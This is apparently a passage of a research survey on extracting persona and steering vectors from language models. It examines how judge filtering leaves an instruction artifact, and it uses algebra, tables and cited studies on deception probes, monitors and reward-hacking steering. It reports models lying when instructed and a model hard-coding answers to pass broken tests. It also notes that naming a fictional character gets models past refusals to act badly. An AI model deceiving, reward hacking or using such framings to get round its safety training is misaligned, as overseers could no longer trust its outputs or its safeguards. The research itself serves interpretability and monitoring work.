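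The cancellation is also less complete in practice than in the formula. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes the original negative prompts for sycophancy and hallucination as simply encouraging the model to be helpful. A chatbot is helpful by default, so it has to take on a character under the positive prompt but hardly under the negative one. If the positive prompt produces a role-playing shift of 1 and the negative prompt a shift of 0.2, 0.8 stays in the vector. The standard recipe can therefore behave much like a one-sided contrast. Prompts for two opposite characters, such as a cruel one and a saintly one, should cancel more of the role-playing shift.

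The formula also assumes that the effects of an instruction add up. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It found that representations of different instructions are linearly separable but affect the output nonlinearly, by selecting which pathways the later layers use. Two instructions can then change the processing in ways that subtraction cannot undo.

### Six occupational roles

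*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what one-sided vectors have in common. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six occupational roles: a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. In each role, the models answered the same 90 questions, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the fields of the other five.

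GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each answer expressed the role, from 0 to 3. The researchers kept answers that scored at least 2, made sense and weren't repetitive. They took the activation for each kept answer and subtracted the activation for the model's answer to the same question under its default prompt. The role vector is a weighted average of these differences, with higher-scoring answers counting for more and the two groups of questions counting equally. These are therefore filtered vectors from a one-sided contrast, although their negative side is the model's ordinary behavior rather than answers a judge selected.

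The researchers extracted each vector 30 times and averaged the results. They then averaged the six role vectors to get a shared direction and measured the share of each vector's squared length that lay along it. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, this share was 36 to 76 percent on Qwen and 65 to 84 percent on Llama. Some overlap is inevitable because each vector contributes to the average. Six perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have a share of one sixth, or about 17 percent. All the measured shares are at least twice that.

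Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered Qwen with each part separately to find out what the shared direction does. An answer counted as a success if it scored 3 for the intended role, was coherent and avoided repetition. Each condition had 540 answers.

| Vector added to Qwen | Gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whole role vector | +22.8 |
| Role-specific part only | +16.9 |
| Shared part only | +4.4 |
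| Random direction | +2.4 |

The role-specific part produced about three quarters of the full gain, while the shared part did little better than a random direction, even though the researchers injected it at a slightly larger size on average. The shared part added at most 8.9 points for any role. So a component can make up much of a vector's length but contribute little to the behavior the vector is supposed to produce.

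The shared part might make the model more willing to adopt any role, but the success measure would largely miss this because it tests whether the model sounds like a particular role, such as a cashier. A direction common to all six roles contains nothing that distinguishes a cashier from an athlete, so it would be surprising if it scored well. A low score would therefore not show that the shared part has no effect.

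The shared part also matters more for monitoring than for steering. On Llama it made up 72 percent of a role vector's squared length on average. If activations shifted only along the shared direction, the projection onto a typical role vector would be about 85 percent of the shift's size (the square root of 0.72). If the same held for an evil vector, a monitor could flag the model whenever it played any character.

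Sampedro Mazon and colleagues don't identify what the shared direction represents, but they consider it consistent with a general shift that comes with adopting any role. They rule out answer length, which was only weakly related to it, and an instruction about answer format, which the default prompt also contained. Qwen's default prompt includes a line stating the model's identity, which the role prompts replaced, so the vectors may partly encode that line's absence. But Llama has no such line by default and its shares were larger, so this can't be the main explanation of the shared direction in both models.

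The researchers also tested one mannerism directly. In 20 to 28 percent of the answers used for extraction, Llama named its own role with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". This is close to a pure instruction artifact, since a real lawyer seldom introduces an answer that way. After they removed these answers and rebuilt the role vectors, each still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.945 with the original, and the average share along the common direction hardly changed. Announcing the role therefore explains little of what the vectors share, although the test removed whole answers and so couldn't isolate the effect of the announcements.

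Some of the shared direction may come from the roles themselves. All six are human occupations, and three involve professors or lawyers, so their vectors should overlap even without an artifact. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found similar overlap between vectors for traits such as agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the trait vectors to be perpendicular removed the overlap but made steering much less effective, apparently because the vectors shared something the model needed to express the traits. A shared direction is therefore a reason to look for an artifact, but it can't be used to measure one.

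### A common direction in two-sided vectors

If the shared direction in the occupational study comes simply from adopting a role, it should shrink when both arms of the contrast adopt one. Both arms do so in Geng and colleagues' study, where the prompts at both poles of every trait include a fictional character. The average of their 385 trait vectors was only 6.8 percent as long as a typical vector. For the six Llama role vectors, the figure would be about 85 percent, assuming they are similar in length to one another. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of trait vectors was 0.003, and subtracting the average from every vector barely changed how well they matched human ratings.

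The order of the poles considerably weakens this evidence that two-sided contrasts remove the shared component. Each vector runs from the first pole of a scale to the second, so reversing the order reverses the vector. The quiz puts the less pleasant pole first in "cruel–kind" but second in "friendly–unfriendly". If every vector contained the same large component, always pointing toward the less pleasant pole, it would have a plus sign in about half the vectors and a minus sign in the other half, and averaging would cancel most of it.

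Averaging vectors with random signs provides almost no evidence about whether they share an axis. If 385 equally long vectors have random signs, their average will typically have about $1/\sqrt{385}$, or 5 percent, of their length, whether they point in unrelated directions or all lie along a single line. The observed 6.8 percent is close to this figure. It rules out a large component that always points toward the second pole, whatever that pole is, but there is no reason to expect a role-playing component to do so. The near-zero mean cosine has the same limitation, since positive and negative similarities cancel.

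A better test would point each vector toward whichever pole is less like the default Assistant before averaging them. Even then, a common direction could reflect real similarities among those poles, such as unpleasantness.

Principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the vectors vary most, largely avoids the problem of signs. In Geng and colleagues' data, the first axis accounts for 37 percent of the variance and the second for 22 percent, so two-sided vectors do have a good deal in common. The first axis runs from factual, diligent and precise to exaggerating, lazy and vague, which Geng and colleagues interpret as intellectual competence. The second separates warm traits from cold ones.

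This first axis also resembles the one Lu and colleagues found among traits, with methodical and conscientious at the Assistant's end, so it may partly measure how far the model has moved from its default character. It also carries information about how people see the characters, because the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.765 to 0.614 when Geng and colleagues removed it from every vector. Measuring the angle between this axis and the Assistant axis, computed on the same Qwen model, would show how closely they coincide. Repeating the extraction with spontaneous behavior would show how much of the overlap depends on instructions.

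## What filtering can and cannot remove

The judge reads only the text of a response, so the filter can only change which responses go into the average. The model still wrote the remaining positive-arm responses under an instruction to show the trait, and the remaining negative-arm responses under an instruction to show the opposite. Simple algebra shows what follows from this, but the argument is a simplification that doesn't come from a published study, and some of its assumptions are doubtful.

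### A model with two factors

Suppose only two things affect a response's average activation: what the prompt asked for, and whether the response shows the trait. Let $I$ be $+1$ in the positive arm and $-1$ in the negative arm, and let $T$ be 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then make four assumptions:

1. The instruction shifts the activation by $a$ in the positive arm and by $-a$ in the negative arm, whatever the model goes on to write.
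2. Showing the trait shifts it by $b$, whatever the prompt asked for.
3. The two shifts add up.
4. The judge makes no mistakes, and the responses that pass are otherwise typical of their arm.

Responses with the same $I$ and $T$ then have the average activation

$$\bar h = m + I a + T b$$

where $m$ is what all the responses share. Spontaneous behavior involves no instruction, so comparing spontaneous responses that do and don't show the trait would give $b$ alone. This is the ideal vector $v^*$ from the previous section.

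Let $q_+$ and $q_-$ be the shares of responses that show the trait in the positive and negative arms. The two arms average $m + a + q_+ b$ and $m - a + q_- b$, so the unfiltered vector is

$$v_{\text{unfiltered}} = 2a + (q_+ - q_-)\,b$$

Filtering with a perfect judge sets $q_+$ to 1 and $q_-$ to 0:

$$v_{\text{filtered}} = 2a + b$$

Filtering restores the trait part to its full size but does not change the instruction artifact, which is $2a$ in both the filtered and unfiltered vectors. Here $a$ is the shift in one arm, whereas the previous section used it for the entire artifact. If the two instructions don't have equal and opposite effects and instead shift the activation by $a_+$ and $a_-$, the artifact is $a_+ - a_-$ with or without the filter.

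To see how much this can matter, suppose that $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 4.

| Share showing the trait (positive arm, negative arm) | Cosine of unfiltered vector with $b$ | Cosine of filtered vector with $b$ | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.887 | 0.894 | above 0.999 |

Filtering helps substantially when the model often ignores its instructions. At trait-expression rates of 0.6 and 0.1, the artifact makes up half of the unfiltered vector's squared length but a fifth of the filtered vector's, because filtering doubles the trait part. If researchers scale both vectors to the same length before steering, the filtered one adds over a third less of the artifact. When the model nearly always obeys, filtering barely changes the artifact's share.

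The last column shows why agreement between vectors is weak evidence that they contain little besides the trait. The filtered and unfiltered vectors have a cosine of 0.95 partly because they contain the same artifact. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that vectors filtered by two different judges had cosines of at least 0.93 is weak evidence for the same reason. Both judges chose from responses to the same opposing instructions, so any artifact would appear in both vectors.

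Checks on how well a vector separates its own training data have a similar weakness. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes one such check, the discriminability index, which projects the positive and negative activations onto the vector and measures how clearly the two groups separate. Filtered groups should score well because they differ in both the trait and the instruction, so a high score can't show how much each contributes.

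In the example, a monitor based on the filtered vector would also respond to the instruction alone. Among responses that don't show the trait, one from the positive arm would project 0.89 further along the vector than one from the negative arm, which is a fifth of the distance between the two groups the filter keeps.

### The responses the filter discards

With 1,000 responses per arm and expression rates of 0.6 and 0.1, the responses fall into four groups:

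| Prompt asks for the trait | Response shows the trait | Number of responses | Average activation | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 600 | $m + a + b$ | keep |
| yes | no | 400 | $m + a$ | discard |
| no | yes | 100 | $m - a + b$ | discard |
| no | no | 900 | $m - a$ | keep |

In the 1,500 responses that remain, the instruction and the behavior always agree, so no analysis of them can separate the two effects. Separating them requires the 500 discarded responses, in which the two disagree. Subtracting the 400 failures in the positive arm from the 600 successes gives $b$, because all 1,000 had the same kind of instruction. Subtracting the 900 ordinary negative-arm responses from those 400 failures gives $2a$, because neither group shows the trait.

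The filter discards these groups because it doesn't change any labels. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a version that labels each response positive or negative according to its prompt, then uses the judge to remove those "inconsistent with the intended behavior". Zeng and colleagues call the two sets trait-expressing and non-trait-expressing, but naming them after the opposite instructions used to generate them would be just as accurate.

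One alternative is to keep every response and relabel it by the judge's verdict, regardless of arm. In the example, the trait-showing group would then contain 600 responses from the positive arm and 100 from the negative arm, while the other group would contain 400 and 900. The difference between the two averages is $b + 1.10a$, so relabeling nearly halves the artifact and raises the cosine with $b$ to 0.96. But relabeling only helps if the model disobeys the system prompt fairly often. At expression rates of 0.98 and 0.02, the artifact would still be $1.92a$.

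Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same problem in deception probes. In the experiment, a system prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the other bit. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on these trials to read the truth might be reading the required answer instead. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing".

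The ambiguity greatly affected how well the probes performed. Jayabahu scored them by AUROC, which is 1 when a probe ranks every case correctly, 0.5 when its ranking is no better than chance, and 0 when its ranking is completely reversed. On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive rivals, a truth probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, although it had about twice as many training examples.

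In another test, two probes were both perfectly accurate on ally trials they hadn't trained on, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Testing a probe on more data with the same ambiguity therefore can't show which label it follows.

Jayabahu also gives a formula for how often an instruction to deceive agrees with actual deception when half of the trials have that instruction and half have an instruction to be honest. Applied to persona vectors, it becomes

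$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - q_-) + q_+\right]$$

If 60 percent of responses express the trait under the prompt that encourages it and 10 percent do under the prompt that discourages it, the instruction matches the behavior in 75 percent of responses. After filtering, it matches in all the remaining responses, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the behavior.

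### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The most direct remedy is to compare responses that show the trait with responses that don't, all written under the same system prompt. The instruction is then the same on both sides and cancels:

$$(m + a + b) - (m + a) = b$$

*Sweep Less, Steer More* defines a steering vector similarly, as the average difference between paired responses that share a prompt, one that exhibits the behavior and one that doesn't. Sharing a prompt removes the instruction's effect from this difference only if the model wrote both responses under that prompt. If the responses come from elsewhere, their text can still differ because of the instructions that produced them.

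Comparing evil and harmless responses pooled across a whole arm mixes in differences between prompts, because each arm uses several prompts and some work better than others. Suppose one evil prompt succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. With equal numbers of responses to each, 90 percent of the evil answers come from the first prompt and 90 percent of the harmless ones from the second. The difference between the groups is then $b$ plus 80 percent of the difference between the two prompts' own effects. Subtracting within each combination of prompt and question, then averaging the results, avoids this. It also prevents the vector from picking up which questions are easiest to answer cruelly.

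The comparison has to use activations from the response, so it can't correct a vector extracted only from the prompt. At the last token of the prompt, all responses to the same prompt and question have the same activation, so the difference between any two is exactly zero. Jayabahu had this problem when trying to separate the wording of an instruction from the behavior it produced, because the probes used activations from the final prompt token.

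The main cost is data, since both kinds of response have to occur under the same prompt. Jayabahu works out how many trials it takes to expect a minimum number in the smaller group:

$$N \ge \frac{n_{\min}}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of trials in the larger group. Getting 25 responses in the smaller group takes 100 trials if the larger group makes up 75 percent, 500 at 95 percent and 2,500 at 99 percent. If every response does what the prompt asks, the smaller group stays empty however many trials are run.

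The original pipeline samples ten responses for each combination of prompt and question. If 60 percent of positive-arm responses show the trait, and the rate is the same for every combination, about 99 percent of combinations will contain both responses that show the trait and responses that don't. If 98 percent show it, only about 18 percent of combinations will contain both. In practice, the responses that don't show the trait probably cluster in certain prompts and questions, which would leave fewer usable combinations.

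The smaller group also makes the result noisier. If we pool 1,000 positive-arm responses and ignore differences between prompts, an estimate of $b$ at an expression rate of 0.6, where filtering can already help, is only about 1.2 times as noisy as the filtered vector from expression rates of 0.6 and 0.1. At 0.98, only 20 responses fail to show the trait, so filtering has almost nothing to remove, and the estimate is about five times as noisy as the filtered vector from rates of 0.98 and 0.02.

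Jayabahu's results suggest that a shortage of disobedient responses is a real problem. When instructed to deceive, Qwen2.5-14B complied on all 1,490 trials where compliance meant lying. On Gemma-2-9B, disobedience ranged from 0 percent for two of the five instruction wordings to 31 percent for another. The overall rate of 13 percent was a poor guide to any single wording, so researchers need to measure the rate for each prompt they intend to use.

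### Studies that come close

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) made a judged comparison with the prompt held fixed, although for a behavior rather than a character trait. The behavior was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately broken tests that it could only pass by cheating. A judge labeled each roughly sentence-length segment of the transcripts by whether it contained hacking.

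For each transcript, they subtracted the average activation of the other segments from that of the hacking segments, then averaged the differences over transcripts. All segments in a transcript had the same initial instructions, so those can't explain the difference. Five of the 24 training transcripts contained no hacking segments and contributed nothing, so this method also lost a small amount of data.

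Holding the prompt fixed didn't remove every unwanted difference. Meek and colleagues built a second vector in the same way from segments in which the model explicitly declined to cheat. Its cosine similarity with the reward-hacking vector was 0.35, even though the two behaviors are opposites. Both kinds of segment tend to come late in the model's reasoning, just before it acts, and the researchers suggest that the vectors share features related to finishing the task. They scaled the vectors to equal length and subtracted the declining vector from the hacking one to cancel their shared component. Steering with the resulting direction reduced reward hacking without a correspondingly large loss of coherence or capability.

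A comparison within one persona prompt could go wrong in a similar way. Many of the non-evil responses to an evil prompt are refusals, so the difference would run from refusal to evil behavior rather than from ordinary behavior to evil behavior. Leaving out refusals would help, but it would shrink the smaller group further.

Lu and colleagues had nearly all the data needed for characters. Their judge sorted responses to the same role prompts into those that fully played the role and those in which the model showed some of the role's attributes but still identified itself as an AI. Roles with at least ten responses of each kind got two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Subtracting one from the other would remove much of the effect of the instruction to be a robot, provided that each of the role's five prompts made up the same share of both sets of responses. But the resulting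 vector would represent how fully the model plays the role, not what distinguishes a robot from a bard.

Luikham's spontaneous deception data contained responses judged deceptive or honest, all to scenarios with a temptation to deceive but no instruction to do so. Luikham balanced the two kinds of response within each list of scenarios but not within each scenario, so the scenarios could differ between the two groups. For instructed deception, Luikham labeled responses by the prompt alone.

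We found no published study that makes a persona vector by subtracting the activations of responses judged low on a trait from those of responses judged high under the same system prompt. We also found none that compares filtered and unfiltered vectors from the same set of responses, though such studies may exist. Geng and colleagues varied how strictly they selected responses, but they had saved activations only for responses that passed their original filter so, as they note, their test can't rule out effects of that filter. Other researchers could avoid this problem by saving activations for every response before discarding any.

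### Where the assumptions could fail

The instruction may have had its strongest effect on the responses that pass the filter. Suppose it shifts responses that show the trait by $1.2a$ and those that don't by $0.7a$. At an expression rate of 0.6, the average shift in the positive arm is still $a$. Keeping only the responses that show the trait then increases the artifact's absolute size from $2a$ to $2.2a$. Comparing responses that do and don't show the trait under the same prompt also leaves some of the artifact, giving $b + 0.5a$, but that vector's cosine with $b$ would be 0.99, against 0.88 for the filtered vector.

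Jayabahu's data are relevant to this possibility but don't settle it. For each of five wordings of an instruction to deceive, Jayabahu trained a probe to recognize the instruction from the other four wordings, then tested it on the remaining one. If the instruction left a stronger trace when the model obeyed, the probe should have scored the trials with actual lies higher. Only two wordings had at least 25 obedient and 25 disobedient trials. The AUROC at the final layer was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so obedience went with a slightly stronger signal in one case and a much weaker one in the other. The two results are hard to compare because they come from different probes, but they give no reason to assume a consistent relation between the instruction signal's strength and obedience.

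The effects of the instruction and the trait may also fail to add. A model that shows malice on request may do so differently from one that shows it against instructions. One way to allow for this is to add a term $ITc$ to the model, where $c$ represents this difference. The filtered vector becomes

$$v_{\text{filtered}} = 2a + b + c$$

and comparing responses within the positive arm gives $b + c$. The corresponding comparison in the negative arm gives $b - c$, so averaging the two recovers $b$. Half the difference between them gives $c$, which makes this a direct test of whether the effects add. Unfortunately, it relies on responses that show the trait despite an instruction to do the opposite. For evil, these are probably very rare.

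Theatrical style is a likely example of $c$. If the model writes theatrically only when it obeys an evil prompt, comparing responses to the same prompt leaves that style in the vector.

Judge errors also do more harm when there is an artifact. Random errors shrink $b$ but leave $2a$ unchanged, so they change the filtered vector's direction as well as its length. If $b$ shrinks to 73 percent of its length, as Geng and colleagues' error rates imply, the filtered vector's cosine similarity with $b$ falls from 0.89 to 0.83.

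A comparison within one prompt has no $2a$ term that could become relatively larger, so random errors only shorten the result. They can shorten it a lot when failures are rare. Suppose 980 of 1,000 positive-arm responses show the trait and the judge wrongly fails 2 percent of them. The comparison group would then contain about 20 responses that show the trait and 20 real failures, and the difference would shrink to about $b/2$.

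Finally, $a$ and $b$ may not be perpendicular. An instruction to be malicious could activate the model's representation of malice even when the response contains none. If $a$ were at 60 degrees to $b$, the filtered vector's cosine with $b$ would be 0.94 instead of 0.89. Part of the supposed artifact would then point in the direction of the trait, and removing it would matter less.

### How large the instruction part is

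All these figures depend on the length of $a$ relative to $b$, and the lengths of 1 and 4 were only an example. If $a$ had a length of 0.25, the filtered vector's cosine with $b$ would be 0.99, and the problem left after filtering would be minor. If both had a length of 4, the cosine would be 0.45.

There is some reason to expect $a$ to be small. Persona vectors average over all of a response's tokens, and the system prompt's influence may fade as the model has more of its own text to build on. An instruction that strongly affects the first few words could then have little effect on the average.

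But the effect doesn't disappear entirely. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) isolates the instruction by holding the text fixed. It places the same true statement after an honest and a dishonest system prompt, as if the model had written it, and trains a classifier on the response tokens to tell which prompt came before. It leaves out the last five tokens so that the classifier can't use whether the completed statement is true. In the two-factor model, this holds $T$ constant and varies only $I$.

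Jayabahu tried a similar design with activations averaged over the response, which is closer to how persona vectors are extracted. The inserted responses didn't state the secret bit, so they contained no lie under either instruction. The probe still identified the instruction with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on scenarios and wordings it hadn't trained on. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the shift that the instruction causes in the activations. But a high AUROC only shows that this shift is consistent enough to detect, not that it is large compared with the trait's.

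The positive-arm responses that the filter discards would give an estimate of the artifact. In the simple model, their average minus the average for negative-arm responses that don't show the trait is $2a$, and the standard pipeline already produces both groups. Researchers would need to exclude refusals, and the remaining discarded responses might still differ in tone from the negative-arm responses. But even a rough estimate could show whether the artifact is closer to a twentieth of the trait's size or to half of it.

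Removing the artifact may also make a vector less useful for steering. Jayabahu steered a Gemma-2-9B model that had been instructed to deceive rivals, using directions from two truth probes, one trained on both allies and rivals and the other on allies only. At layer 32, the probe trained on both was the better measure of truth. On rival trials where the true bit was 1, switching from negative to positive steering raised the share of truthful answers by 13 percentage points along that probe's direction and by 45 points along the ally-only probe's direction. This task is very different from changing a model's personality, but a persona vector could also steer well partly because it contains the instruction. Researchers who only want to change behavior might reasonably keep that component, while those who want to monitor a trait have more reason to remove it.

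### Removing the system prompt from view

Rerunning the model on its finished responses without the system prompt, as in the previous section, removes only the part of $a$ that depends on the prompt being in the context. Any effect the instruction had on the text of the responses remains.

*VSPO* (2026) also avoids instructing the small model under study to show the property. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites the small model's ordinary responses toward opposite ends of the property, and the vector comes from the small model's activations on the rewritten texts. Claude still writes under an instruction to show the property, so if it exaggerates the property or relies on a few stock phrases, the vector can capture those as well.

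The deception data in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) show how much the texts can differ. The researchers added instructions such as "Please be deceptive in your response" while a model generated answers, then removed the instructions. A judge labeled each answer against the original prompt. If a prompt didn't produce both a truthful and a deceptive answer, they sampled again up to ten times before discarding the prompt. In the final data for a 70-billion-parameter model, deceptive answers averaged 242 tokens and truthful ones 291.

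That gap in length could come from the instruction to deceive, but deceptive answers might also be shorter because they leave things out. We can test this with the 27 to 29 percent of deceptive answers that came from prompts without an explicit instruction to deceive. If those answers are as short as the other deceptive ones, deception itself explains the gap. If they are as long as the truthful ones, the gap is an effect of the instruction that remains after the prompt is removed.

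## Refusals, thresholds and the responses that survive

Filtering removes responses that would clearly spoil a persona vector, but it doesn't remove the instruction artifact. It also changes the mix of questions, prompts and traits behind the vectors, because responses pass the filter far more often for some of them than for others.

### Refusals, half-played roles and broken text

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a response the filter should remove. When a prompt told Google's Gemma-3-27B to play a sadistic character, it replied that it was "programmed to be a harmless AI assistant" and praised empathy and personal growth. With a small amount of steering, the same prompt produced a villain's monologue about betrayal and screaming. Without a filter, the refusal would count as a positive-arm response.

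A refusal also differs from ordinary helpful text, so it does more than dilute the vector. Let $E$, $R$ and $K$ be the average activations of evil answers, refusals and kind answers. If 30 percent of the positive arm refuses, the rest is evil and the whole negative arm is kind, the unfiltered vector is

$$0.7E + 0.3R - K = 0.7(E-K) + 0.3(R-K)$$

The first term is a shorter version of the filtered vector, and the second points from kind answers to refusals. Steering with the sum would push the model toward both malice and refusal. If $E-K$ and $R-K$ are perpendicular and equally long, the unfiltered vector has a cosine of 0.92 with the filtered one when 30 percent of responses are refusals, and 0.55 when 60 percent are.

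Responses that only partly play a role are harder to sort. Lu and colleagues kept them separate from responses that fully play it, so each of their 275 roles could produce two vectors, or 550 in all. Qwen 3 32B produced 463 vectors, Gemma 2 27B 448 and Llama 3.3 70B 377. They required at least ten responses per vector, which is a low minimum because each role had 1,200 responses, so a vector could be based on less than 1 percent of the responses for its role.

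Incoherent text is mostly a problem with partly trained models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not extract vectors from some of the earliest training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B because the responses made no sense or didn't show the trait. The share of responses that passed the filter generally rose at later checkpoints, but it didn't track how well the vectors worked. Some vectors from checkpoints where few responses passed steered as strongly as those from checkpoints where most did.

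A comparison of ways to elicit evil gave a similar result. Dialogues had a much lower yield than character descriptions, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave responses steered with the dialogue vector an average evil score of 21.0, against 15.9 for the description vector. Scores varied too much between responses to show that dialogues are better, and on a second model, Apertus-8B, the dialogue vector had the weakest average effect. But a low yield doesn't rule out a working vector, because yield mainly measures how often the model followed its instructions.

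### How the prompt affects the yield

Geng and colleagues give the most detailed yield figures. They tried their three kinds of system prompt on 402 trait scales and kept a scale if at least ten responses at each pole passed the filter. On 54 of the scales, one pole was morally worse than the other.

| What the prompt named | Scales that survived (of 402) | Harmful poles with too few responses (of 54) | Agreement with human trait structure (220 shared traits) |
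|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 (63%) | 18 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 (77%) | 5 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 (96%) | 0 | 0.775 |

Geng and colleagues attribute the failures at harmful poles to safety training, which makes the model refuse instructions to act badly. Naming a character gets around this, so a model that refuses to be "cunning" may still agree to play Petyr Baelish.

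Safety training can't explain most of the losses, however. Of the 147 scales that failed with trait-only prompts, at most 18 failed because of a harmful pole. Many of the others probably failed because the responses were too bland to score above 70 or below 30. Naming a character gives the model more information about how to respond than a single adjective does, which would explain why only 17 scales failed when the prompts named both a character and a trait.

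These losses leave the trait-only set without a third of the harmful poles, so a map of the model's traits based on that set would underrepresent the harmful ones.

The last column of the table covers only traits that survived under all three kinds of prompt, so differences in coverage can't explain why agreement rises with yield. But this doesn't show that a higher yield makes better vectors. Trait-only prompts probably left fewer responses per trait, which would make those vectors noisier. The comparison also favors prompts that name characters, because the human data are ratings of fictional characters and Geng and colleagues used those ratings to choose the characters in the prompts.

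### Moving the threshold

If the threshold mattered a great deal, two research groups could get different vectors from the same responses. Geng and colleagues tested this by making their selection stricter, either with more extreme score cutoffs or by keeping a fixed number of the most extreme responses at each pole. The table gives results for the 112 traits that had enough responses under every rule. The last column compares the relations among the vectors with those under the original cutoffs.

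| Responses kept | Agreement with human trait structure | Correlation with original relations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 or above 70 (original) | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Below 20 or above 80 | 0.865 | 0.998 |
| Below 10 or above 90 | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| 30 most extreme per pole | 0.854 | 0.980 |
| 20 most extreme per pole | 0.845 | 0.972 |
| 10 most extreme per pole | 0.832 | 0.958 |

Stricter selection made little difference and slightly reduced agreement at the extremes, perhaps because averages over fewer responses are noisier. But every rule selected from responses that had already passed the original cutoffs, which had removed refusals and neutral answers. The test therefore supports using 70 rather than 80 or 90, but it can't show the effect of using no filter or a cutoff of 50.

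The 112 traits are also unusually easy, since each needed at least ten very extreme responses per pole. Under the original cutoffs, their agreement with the human data was 0.864, compared with 0.765 for all 385 traits. Traits that the model expresses weakly may be more sensitive to the threshold.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) includes an unfiltered comparison, although it studies reasoning habits and not personality. Models that reason step by step often stop to check their work, and an earlier method located these moments by searching for words such as "wait". Zhuang and colleagues reran the model ten times from each of these points and kept the points where it usually stopped to check again. Of 541 points, 93 percent failed this test, leaving about 36.

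When the vectors were used to reduce unproductive checking on math problems, the model answered 42.6 percent correctly with the unfiltered vector and 49.6 percent when the filter required the behavior to recur in at least 80 percent of reruns. Accuracy fell at a threshold of 90 percent because too few examples remained.

They explain the gain with a simple model. Points where the language model isn't really checking its work add noise but no signal, so removing them brings the vector closer to the true direction until the loss of data outweighs the benefit. The same reasoning should apply to positive-arm responses that don't show the trait. But the experiment didn't instruct the language model to check its work, so it provides no evidence about instruction artifacts.

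### Traits the model shows by default

A trait's yield also depends on how the model behaves when it isn't prompted to show the trait. Zeng and colleagues measured this behavior in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for 53 traits: 17 relevant to clinicians, 19 general ones, 8 for elementary school teaching and 9 for AI agents.

For each trait they measured the average judge score without steering, $B$, and the gain at the highest steering strength, $\Delta$, averaged over several layers. They then sorted the traits into three categories:

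- Natural traits have $B \ge 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$. The model already shows them strongly, and steering adds little.
- Steerable traits have $B < 70$ and $\Delta \ge 10$, and their scores rise with steering strength in at least one layer.
- Intractable traits have $B < 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$, or the prompts fail to produce a usable contrast.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B (natural, steerable, intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (natural, steerable, intractable) |
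|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 (without evil) |
| Elementary teaching | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| AI agent | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The categories are fairly robust to the choice of cutoffs. Moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed no labels, and moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed at most ten per model. The natural category partly reflects the limits of the scale, though, because a trait with a baseline score of 95 can't gain more than 5 points.

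These categories describe how traits respond to steering, not how many responses survive filtering, but the baseline suggests which arm will lose more responses. I would expect larger losses in the arm whose prompt goes against the model's usual behavior. That is the negative arm for a natural trait such as curiosity and the positive arm for a steerable trait such as sarcasm.

Evil in gpt-oss-20b is the extreme case. The model refused so consistently that none of its responses to the positive prompts survived the filter. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less ethical. Its responses averaged 55.6 for evil under the positive prompts and 3.8 under the negative ones. When they added the vector to the original model, its evil score reached 61.6 at the best layer and strength. A model can therefore have a direction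 for a trait even when the filter leaves no responses to extract it from.

Lu and colleagues used a different rule for the 240 traits in their study of the Assistant persona. They kept a trait only if at least ten "system prompt pairs" had scores at least 50 points apart. Each trait had only five pairs of prompts, so they presumably counted pairs of responses to the same question. Their rule requires a large gap between the two scores, whereas the usual cut requires each response to fall on the correct side of 50. A pair scoring 55 and 45 passes the usual cut but is too close to count toward the ten. A pair scoring 95 and 60, which a natural trait might produce, fails both tests.

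The rule removed at most one of the 240 traits in each of the three models. It also applied to whole traits rather than individual responses. Lu and colleagues describe averaging the positive and negative responses for each trait that passed, and they don't mention discarding the weaker ones. Their trait vectors may therefore be closer to unfiltered vectors than their role vectors are.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

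The three traits in the original work probably lose responses in different ways. The details below are inferred from how models usually behave, not from published counts for each arm.

For the evil trait, nearly all the responses that fail the filter should come from the positive arm. The negative prompts call for ordinary helpfulness, which chatbots provide anyway, while the positive prompts call for behavior that safety training discourages. Even the less ethical version of gpt-oss-20b averaged 55.6 with a standard deviation of 41 points, so a cut at 50 would probably still have removed many of its responses. The remaining responses will tend to come from the prompts and questions where the model complies most readily.

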